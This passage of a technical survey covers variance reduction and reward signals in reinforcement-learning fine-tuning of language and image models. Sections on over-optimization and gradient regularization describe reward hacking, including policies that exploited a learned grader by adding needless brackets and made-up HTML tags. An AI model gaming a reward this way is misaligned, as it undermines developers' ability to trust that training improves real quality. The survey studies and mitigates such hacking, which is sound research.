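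In theory, the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a gradient of length $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$ for REINFORCE and $\epsilon^{-3}$ for later relatives of SVRPG, according to *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026). Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as many samples with REINFORCE and 8 times as many with the later methods. Xu, Gao and Gu (2019) proved a rate between these two for SVRPG itself in *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*. They also showed that the variance of the importance weights depends on the distance between the two policies' parameters.

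Most of these proofs assume a fixed limit on the variance of the ratios. Paczolay and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because the variance can be infinite even for simple Gaussian policies, and they describe the measured gains over REINFORCE as modest. Their algorithm uses defensive sampling, which draws from a mixture of the two policies. If half the samples come from each, no ratio to the mixture can exceed 2. The algorithm therefore achieves the faster rate without assuming a limit on the variance.

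In *Revisiting Variance Reduction In Policy Gradients for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Gu (2025) adapt SVRPG to language models with a KL penalty. They derive the loss functions and clip the ratios to keep them stable. With clipping, the subtracted term no longer averages exactly to the snapshot's gradient, which biases the estimate. Each small batch also requires gradients under both the current policy and the snapshot. Zhang and Gu report no experiments, so they give no evidence that the method lowers variance or improves training in a language model.

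Response length is likely to be the main obstacle. Under the idealization above, keeping the effective sample size at 90% for responses of 2,000 tokens requires $\tau$ to stay below about 0.007. The policy could then change a typical token's probability by only about 0.7% before it needed a new snapshot and another large batch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of up to six percentage points over DAPO on competition mathematics, but its method uses truncated importance ratios, a corrected KL objective and regular updates to the reference policy, not a snapshot control variate.

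## Backpropagating through the reward model

Importance ratios, baselines and pair weights all use the reward as a number that multiplies a score vector. A learned reward model is also a differentiable network, so its derivative with respect to a response gives the small change to that response that would raise the reward fastest. The pathwise gradient propagates this derivative back through the sampling process to the policy's parameters.

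### The pathwise gradient

Write the response as $y = f(\theta,\varepsilon)$, a differentiable function of the parameters and of random noise $\varepsilon$ whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$. The derivative can then move inside the expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[r(f(\theta,\varepsilon))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_y r(y)\right]$$

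Suppose a policy outputs a single number, $y = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The reward is $-(y-c)^2$, and $d = \theta - c$ is the policy's distance from the best value. The pathwise estimate from one sample is $-2(d+\sigma\varepsilon)$, while the score-function estimate used by REINFORCE is $r(y)\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. Both average to the true gradient, $-2d$, but their variances are very different:

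$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{path}} = 4\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{score}} = \frac{d^4}{\sigma^2} + 14d^2 + 15\sigma^2$$

| $d$ | $\sigma$ | Pathwise | Score function | Score function, mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 222 | 82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 114 | 8.1 |

The optimal baseline lowers the score-function variance only to $8d^2 + 6\sigma^2$. The pathwise estimate uses the slope of the reward at the sampled point, whereas the score-function estimate recovers that slope from the correlation between noise and reward, which takes many samples.

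The gap widens when the output has many parts. Suppose it consists of 10,000 such numbers, each with its own parameter, and the total reward is the sum of their rewards. With $d = \sigma = 1$, the pathwise variance for each parameter is still 4. The score-function variance, with the mean reward as baseline, is about 60,000, because the rewards of the other 9,999 numbers add noise to each parameter's estimate.

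This advantage depends on a smooth reward. Adding a ripple of $0.1\sin(100y)$ changes the reward by at most 0.1 and, at $\sigma = 1$, barely affects the expected gradient. But the ripple's slope ranges from −10 to 10, which raises the pathwise variance from 4 to 54. A right-or-wrong reward has zero slope almost everywhere, so the pathwise estimate is zero even when the true gradient is not.

### Image generators and DRaFT

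Diffusion models generate an image by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it over many steps, using the same network each time. Flow-matching models are similar, but their network predicts a velocity that moves the noise towards an image. In both cases the image consists of continuous numbers and every step is differentiable. Suitable reward models also exist, such as HPSv2 and PickScore, which are networks fitted to people's choices between pairs of images.

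*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To save memory, DRaFT stores only the input to each step, recomputes the rest during the backward pass, and trains a small set of added weights (LoRA). The paper's methods maximised an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method.

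DRaFT-K differentiates only the last $K$ denoising steps and treats the partly denoised image before them as a constant. DRaFT-LV, the low-variance form, differentiates only the final step, but for several copies of the image. It makes the extra copies by adding a little fresh noise to the finished image and denoising it again, then combines the reward gradients from all the copies. With two extra copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation. The copies share a prompt and nearly the same image, so averaging over them cannot remove the variance that comes from sampling the prompt and image.

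The table gives HPSv2 scores after 10,000 training steps with HPSv2 as the reward:

| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 1, several noise draws (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

Backpropagating through the full chain gives an unbiased gradient, yet it performed worst. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, at each step. If each Jacobian lengthened the gradient by 10%, 50 of them would lengthen it 117-fold. Clark and colleagues observed such growth, and clipping the gradient closed only part of the performance gap between backpropagating through the full chain and through only the last step.

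### The bias from truncation

Truncation leaves out the effect of the earlier steps on the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes DRaFT-K as having zero reward guidance before the last $K$ steps. The earlier steps still change because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues had to use the trained weights for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, even though training had differentiated through only the last few.

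They also found that the one-step gradient was nearly perpendicular to gradients through more than 30 steps. Noise in the longer gradients could also contribute to this difference, so it is not a clean measure of bias.

For video, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) accepts the bias and measures the effect of longer chains. Its overall score rose from 53.16 with one differentiated step to 54.36 with two, 55.05 with three and 55.38 with four. Peak memory grew from 56 to 75 GB. The gain from the fourth step was close in size to the variation between runs.

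Reward gradients can also reach the early steps without chaining the derivatives. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowBP, which first generates an image without storing what a backward pass needs. It then reruns the network at a few chosen steps, which can include early ones, and holds the inputs to most of them fixed. Each chosen step receives a direct gradient, and at most one Jacobian connects an earlier step to a later one. FlowBP's three variants beat earlier reward-backpropagation methods on most metrics for three image generators. Its gradient is still biased, because it leaves out most of the indirect effects of early steps on later ones.

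*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a regression. The network learns a correction to the original model's steps, with a target computed by carrying the reward's derivative backwards along a sampled path. An exact backward calculation would include derivatives of the correction itself, which take a lot of computation, and Adjoint Matching drops them. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the result is generally not the true pathwise gradient but has the same optimal solution. Simply cutting the chain of derivatives doesn't guarantee that the optimal solution stays the same.

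### Discrete tokens and the Gumbel-softmax

Because sampled tokens are discrete, a language model's output has no pathwise gradient. The Gumbel-softmax replaces each token with a blend of the whole vocabulary. Token $i$ gets the weight

$$z_i = \frac{\exp\big((l_i+\varepsilon_i)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((l_j+\varepsilon_j)/\lambda\big)}$$

where $l_i$ is the policy's logit for the token, $\varepsilon_i$ is independent standard Gumbel noise, and $\lambda$ is a temperature. Choosing the token with the largest $l_i + \varepsilon_i$ would give an exact sample from the policy. The softmax turns that choice into a differentiable mixture, which approaches a single token as $\lambda$ falls to zero. The reward model then reads the weighted average of the token embeddings.

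The toy policy with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0 shows the cost. Suppose the reward of a blend is simply the weight on A:

| Estimator | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.248 | 0.35 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the variance is low, but the gradient is a third too small. Lowering the temperature nearly removes the bias and makes the variance larger than REINFORCE's. (As before, subtracting the mean reward brings REINFORCE's variance to zero here.)

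The bias can also reverse the update. Reward models learn from real text, so their scores for blends of responses can be arbitrary. For example, if $z$ is the weight on A, adding $\sin(2\pi z)$ to the reward leaves the rewards of A and B unchanged, but at $\lambda = 1$ it changes the expected gradient from 0.167 to −0.15, which pushes the policy towards the worse response.

One way to limit this problem is to score real tokens and use the blend only for the derivative, but then the derivative is computed at a different input from the one scored. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* measures this mismatch by the distance between the real token's embedding and the blend's. It feeds the reward model a mixture of the two embeddings, with a weight that adapts at each position.

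Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, used the Gumbel-softmax to train dialogue systems for tasks such as booking hotels. They first compared it with REINFORCE on a toy problem with 30 options, whose rewards ranged from 0.501 to 0.533. REINFORCE's variance started at about $10^{-2}$ and fell to about $10^{-4}$, while the variance of the Gumbel-softmax estimator stayed at $10^{-6}$. The Gumbel-softmax found the best option, while REINFORCE converged to a worse one.

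REINFORCE's variance fell because the policy became nearly certain of one option, which shrinks that option's score vector and the gradient towards zero, not because the estimates improved. The comparison also gave REINFORCE no baseline. For a softmax policy that starts with equal probabilities, almost all of the initial variance came from the reward's offset of 0.5, and subtracting the mean reward would cut it from about 0.009 to 0.000003, close to that of the relaxed estimator.

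In the dialogue task itself, adding the Gumbel-softmax update raised a combined score for task completion and fluency from 106.27 to 106.83 with one reward model and from 106.40 to 106.54 with another. The runs without the update had no policy-gradient term, so these small gains don't show how it compares with REINFORCE on real dialogue.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models that reason with blended tokens. It instead uses the known distribution of the Gumbel noise to compute the probability ratios for a GRPO-style update, in which the reward is still only a multiplier.

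### Token rewards from a judge's gradients

A reward model's derivatives can also divide credit among tokens without passing through the policy's samples. In February 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, applied this idea to a language model that judges whether a response meets a criterion, such as a point that a medical answer should cover. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy and answers "True" or "False". One backward pass gives the gradient $g_t$ of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to each token's embedding $e_t$. The token's reward is a share of the response's reward $r$:

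$$r_t = r\,\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad b_t = g_t^\top e_t$$

The product $b_t$ estimates, to first order, how much the token contributed to the verdict, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. A version of GRPO then computes each token's advantage from the sum of its reward and the rewards of later tokens.

For three tokens with $b_t$ of 2, 0 and −2 and $\tau = 1$, the shares are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The last token gets a small positive reward although it made the verdict less likely. The method also changes the expected update. Ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore rewards that come before a token because the token cannot affect them. Here the judge processes the whole response before dividing the credit, so a late token affects the shares of earlier ones. If the verdict depended on the last token but the first received 90% of the credit, ignoring earlier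 rewards would limit the last token's learning signal to at most a tenth of the full reward.

Despite this bias, Grad2Reward outperformed GRPO on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 with GRPO and 44.5 with Grad2Reward. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.8 with GRPO and 51.1 with Grad2Reward. Replacing the self-judge with larger models changed the Qwen result only slightly, to between 43.7 and 45.9.

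Giving every token its own reward is not enough, because the results also depend heavily on how the shares are computed. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the length of $g_t$ instead of its product with the embedding. They report that this beats GRPO on every benchmark, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in their main results, the length-based versions did worse on two of four benchmarks, including HealthBench, where they scored 38.0 and 38.7.

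### Following the reward model's errors

The main objection to differentiating the reward is that the policy follows the reward model's errors directly. Fitting the scores to people's choices does not ensure that the slopes between training examples are right. In the Gaussian example, the ripple of $0.1\sin(100y)$ could be such an error. It averages out at $\sigma = 1$, but at $\sigma = 0.01$ its slope can add as much as 6 to the expected gradient, compared with a true gradient of size 2 at $d = 1$. REINFORCE has the same expected gradient, so it would follow the ripple too, but differentiating the reward has lower variance, which makes the policy better at exploiting the error.

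Clark and colleagues deliberately induced over-optimization by rewarding images that an image classifier mistook for another animal. Given the prompt "mouse" and the target class "cat", the generator kept the mouse's shape and added cat-like textures. Over-optimization also happened unintentionally under the aesthetic reward, where images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward network's units did not prevent the collapse.

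Scoring the images with a second reward model gives a rough measure of how much of the improvement is real. When DRaFT-1 trained on PickScore, its HPSv2 score rose by less than a quarter as much as when it trained on HPSv2. Some of that gap exists because the two reward models measure different things. The low-variance form did clearly better than DRaFT-1 when both trained on HPSv2, but its HPSv2 score was no better than DRaFT-1's when both trained on PickScore.

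In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend methods that stay close to the pretrained model when the reward comes from limited data. They consider reward backpropagation better suited to accurate, differentiable rewards, where its speed is an advantage.

Developers can also add a constraint to backpropagation. Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and scaling down the added LoRA weights after training, and found that scaling preserved the most quality under the second reward model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that a KL penalty on the sampling process can fail to give the intended balance between reward and closeness to the original model, because the finished image still depends on the starting noise. In a sampler that adds no further noise, the starting noise fully determines the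 image, and the penalised objective leaves the model unchanged. They prove that a particular schedule of added noise removes this dependence and gives the intended balance.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee et al., October 2026) proposed constraining the generated images themselves. One version adds a bonus for an image's distance from the policy's other images and subtracts its average distance from the pretrained model's images. At the same score on a test of following prompts, diversity was 0.174 with a KL-style penalty alone and between 0.193 and 0.225 with the three versions of the new method, compared with 0.302 before training. These experiments used the reward only as a multiplier, so they confirm that collapse does not require differentiating the reward. They did not test whether the same constraints would work as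 well for a policy trained with the reward's derivative.

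## Flat rewards and reward-model errors

Baselines, pair weights and importance ratios are all meant to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. A precise estimate is of little use if the gradient is close to zero, or if errors in the reward model make it point the wrong way. The literature uses "variance" for several different quantities, so diagnosing these problems requires being clear about which one is meant.

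### Three kinds of variance

Gradient variance measures the noise in an update. Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among a policy's responses to one prompt. Preference variance is the variance of the preference probability $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ over pairs of responses that the policy writes to one prompt. Swapping the two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the average of $p$ is one half and

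$$\mathrm{PVar} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big]$$

which can't exceed 0.25.

A one-parameter policy with two possible responses shows how far the three can come apart. The last column is for a single sampled response:

| Rewards | Reward variance | Preference variance | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0, equally likely, mean reward as baseline | 25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 10.01 and 10, equally likely, no baseline | 0.000025 | 0.000003 | 25 |
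| 100 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0, mean reward as baseline | 10 | 0.0005 | 10 |

In the first row, the rewards are far apart, but the update has no noise. In the second, the rewards are almost equal, and all the noise comes from the offset they share. In the third, one rare and enormous reward makes reward variance high, but preference variance is low because nearly every pair is a tie. Low reward variance can't occur with high preference variance, because the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, which limits preference variance to an eighth of reward variance on the same scale.

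### Small spread, small gradient

Subtracting the mean reward $\bar r$ doesn't change the expected update, so $g = \mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)\,s]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\lVert g\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

*RAGEN-2* proves that the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the square root of its reward variance. In the one-parameter policy, the gradient equals this bound. In the second row of the table, the reward standard deviation is 0.005 and the score vectors have length 0.5, so the true gradient is their product, 0.0025.

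The bound doesn't depend on how good the responses are. If they all earn about the same reward, the gradient is near zero whether that reward is high or low. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) stresses this point and proves that it also holds for PPO. The silent groups in GRPO are the sampled version of this problem.

Adam doesn't solve this problem, because it rescales the batch gradient as a whole and not each prompt's share of it. Scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise along with the signal.

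Developers can instead draw fewer samples where rewards are flat. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restarts generation from partly written responses. The probability of choosing each one is proportional to how often the policy reaches it times the standard deviation of the reward across its continuations. The method beat GRPO on hard mathematics problems and long agent tasks while generating fewer tokens per update.

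### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. Suppose three sensible answers have true rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0. One reward model gives them 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and gives gibberish −1, all in the right order. A policy that never writes gibberish then gets almost the same reward for every answer. A second reward model gives the three answers 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts the last two in the wrong order. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer and starts with equal probabilities, training on the second model initially raises the true expected reward 56 times as fast as training on the first.

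Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a bound on training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until a prompt's expected reward, under either the reward model or the true reward, has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \frac{1}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the initial policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts, $L$ is the maximum response length, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $J$ is the largest norm that the derivative of the policy's logits with respect to its parameters reaches during training. Cutting the reward variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

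A small initial gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, so the proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. It assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise, and infinitely small steps. The bound is also loose, since the factor $8L^2$ alone is eight million for responses of 1,000 tokens. It is more useful as evidence for the mechanism than for predicting training time, and it doesn't imply that high reward variance makes training fast.

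For policies with a separate logit for every response, Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher reward than the rest. Another theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy, since a model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses but similar rewards to another's.

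To test this, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. A stronger reward model played the part of the true reward. They fitted five reward models to its labels, with different shares of training pairs from the policy itself and the rest from UltraFeedback, and added a version of the true reward that keeps every ranking but compresses the differences. All the rewards were on a common scale:

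| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a fitted model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of reward variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward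 functions, including one built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly a result of the experiment's design.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a fitted reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with that score.

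Razin and colleagues tried scaling the rewards up, but this did not change the pattern in preliminary tests. Training the reward model on the policy's responses seems to be a better fix. In their table, it doubled the model's reward variance and raised its accuracy on those responses, but lowered its accuracy elsewhere.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

DPO has no explicit reward, so *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses preference variance to find the prompts worth labelling. Preference variance is low for a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?", which produces near-identical answers. It can be high for a request for help with hacking, because the responses can range from a refusal to full instructions.

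Their main theorem bounds the DPO gradient for one prompt:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert \;\le\; 8\,\beta\,L\,J\;\mathrm{PVar}_\theta^{1/3}$$

As before, $L$ is the response length and $J$ is the size of the logits' derivative. $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is the variance of the policy's implied preferences $q$, which are calculated from its implicit rewards. The proof splits pairs into those with $q$ close to one half, which contribute little on average, and the rest, which must be rare if the variance is low.

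The problem is that the proof draws both responses from the policy and calls the first one the winner regardless of quality, which is equivalent to labelling each pair with a coin flip. The expected coefficient on the contrast direction is then $\beta(\tfrac12 - q)$, which pushes the policy back towards the reference. Drawing the labels from the policy's own implied preferences wouldn't fix the theorem, because then $p = q$ and the expected coefficient $\beta(p-q)$ is zero for every pair.

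With real labels the stated bound fails at the first step of training. The policy equals the reference, every $q$ is one half, and $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is exactly zero, yet DPO plainly has a gradient. A correct version for that step uses the true preference probabilities $p$ in place of $q$. If the responses come from the policy, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\beta\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[(p-\tfrac12)(s_1-s_2)]\big\rVert \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PVar}\;\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

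Later in training, $\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]$ takes the place of preference variance.

In practice, Guo and colleagues use a quantity close to the right one. They sample five responses per prompt and compute $p$ with an external reward model. Their second theorem is meant to connect this estimate to the first theorem by adding error terms inside the cube root. One of those terms is twice the largest disagreement, over all possible responses, between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model. A disagreement of 0.125 on a single response adds as much as the maximum preference variance, so the theorem is of little help in distinguishing useful prompts from useless ones.

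A simpler argument for the method is that choosing prompts with high preference variance selects both large expected coefficients and reliable labels. Preference variance is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ over a prompt's pairs. Each term is the signal in one label at the start of DPO, and the label noise shrinks as this signal grows.

In the experiments, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the half of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest preference variance reached a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the bottom half. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. Choosing prompts by preference variance also worked better than choosing them by the largest reward gap between any two responses, with reward models of one, three and eight billion parameters, probably because one outlier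 can create a large gap. For example, rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a larger maximum gap than 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, but a lower preference variance.

The most striking result uses the preference labels that come with UltraFeedback:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
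| All prompts, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| All prompts, end of training | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

Guo and colleagues call the 37.0% significantly higher than the 36.5%, but they give standard errors of 1% to 2%, so the 0.5-point difference is well within the noise. The result is more safely read as showing that a tenth of the prompts did as well as all of them. The comparison doesn't include a run on a random tenth, which might have come close too. The saving in labels also assumes that a usable reward model already exists, since the selection depends on one.

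### Precise estimates of the wrong gradient

Large gradients and low noise help only if the reward is right. Write the learned reward as $r = r^* + e$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e$ is the reward model's error. For $B$ independent responses, each contributing variance $V_1$, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true reward's gradient $g^*$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g - g^*\rVert^2 = \frac{V_1}{B} + \big\lVert\mathbb{E}[e\,s]\big\rVert^2$$

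Using more responses shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If $V_1$ is 100 and the second term is 1, the total is 2 with 100 responses and 1.01 with 10,000. An error shared by every response to a prompt is a harmless offset, so the damage comes only from errors that differ among the responses the policy is likely to write.

In the toy policy with equally likely responses A and B, suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model scores A correctly and gives B 1.5, perhaps because B is longer. The true gradient is 0.25. With the mean of the model's scores as the baseline, every sampled response gives a gradient estimate of exactly −0.125, so the estimate has zero variance but each update makes the policy worse.

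The error term also usually gets worse during training. The policy moves towards responses with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023. As optimisation against an imperfect reward model continued, performance under a stronger "gold" reward model eventually dropped. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses. Best-of-$n$ computes no gradient, so gradient noise can't be the cause.

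Uncertainty weights can reduce the influence of doubtful rewards, but they miss errors that the reward model is confident about. Updating the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the drift more directly, but it requires new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to update the reward model without new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average reward for a prompt. It takes the policy's responses that score clearly above or below this prediction and trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two sets' scores.

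The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with it improved from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2. But SAVE adds no new information about what people prefer, so it can't detect an overrated response and will tend to raise its score further. Part of the benefit may come from separating responses that the current policy writes, which increases reward variance.

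### Gradient regularization

Another approach is to keep the policy in regions where the reward model is more likely to be right. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in a response brings a large jump in reward. They subtract a penalty on the squared length of the gradient from the expected reward $R(\theta)$:

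$$\max_\theta\; R(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta R(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. The method instead computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it, and computes the gradient again:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\lVert g\rVert^2 \approx \frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon g)-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

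Both gradients use the same sampled responses, which keeps the extra computation low. In one mathematics run, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

The theory has two parts. For a Gaussian policy and a smooth learned reward, a flat maximum limits how often two similar actions can have very different rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually, each pair with such a jump must be one that the reward model gets wrong. For pairs within a distance $\delta$ whose learned rewards differ by more than $K$, the extra Bradley-Terry loss is at least

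$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(\Lambda\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is how often the policy produces such pairs and $\Lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change. If $K = 3$, $\Lambda\delta = 0.5$ and a tenth of pairs qualify, the extra loss is at least 0.022.

Sharp peaks imply reward-model errors, but a flat region can be wrong too, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The compressed reward of Razin and colleagues has the opposite problem, since it makes no ranking errors but gives a flat objective. Applying the theory to text also requires a measure of distance between responses under which the true reward is smooth, but changing a single digit can make a correct proof wrong.

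There is a second reading of the penalty that needs none of this. The algorithm works with the gradient of a batch, and

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$$

so penalising its length discourages noisy updates as well as steep objectives. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly, by periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one. As training continues after the reward has stopped rising, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the objective and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fall together. In summarisation, resets raised a one-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. None of the weaker KL penalties they tried matched this.

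The explicit penalty then replaced the KL penalty altogether. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models. In the first two columns GPT-4.1-nano compares answers with a reference, and in the last two the training reward comes from a small language model that grades solutions:

| Regularization | Instructions, 1.5B (%) | Instructions, 3B (%) | GSM8K, 0.5B (%) | GSM8K, 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
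| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without the regularization penalty, the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9%. In these runs, the policies learned to exploit the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as this reward hacking began. The penalty prevented the collapse, but the grader's errors still did harm. When a rule-based check of the final answer replaced the grader, the two models reached 56.2% and 75.7% with the same penalty.

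### Close pairs in reward-model training

Some of the error $e$ comes from how developers fit the reward model. As Xie and colleagues found, the size of a pair's update depends on the distance between the two responses' representations as well as on the prediction error. Write $h$ for the network's final representation of a response and $v$ for the weights of the linear layer that turns it into a reward. For the gradient with respect to $v$, the relation is exact:

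$$\lVert\nabla_v\mathcal{L}\rVert = \sigma(-d)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

Here $d$ is the reward gap, so $\sigma(-d)$ is the prediction error. For the rest of the network, the same product gives an upper bound if the network is smooth.

The distance between two responses' representations also limits the difference between their rewards. This difference is $v^\top(h_1-h_2)$, which can't exceed $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$. Responses with similar representations therefore get similar rewards, and a policy that produces many such responses has low reward variance. The pairs that could train the reward model to distinguish these responses also produce the weakest updates.

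Xie and colleagues propose a correction, NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$, where $\mu$ is a running average of that distance. The weight doesn't depend on the label, so it leaves the best reward gap for each pair unchanged.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss (%) | Reasoning, NormBT (%) | Average, standard loss (%) | Average, NormBT (%) |
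|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

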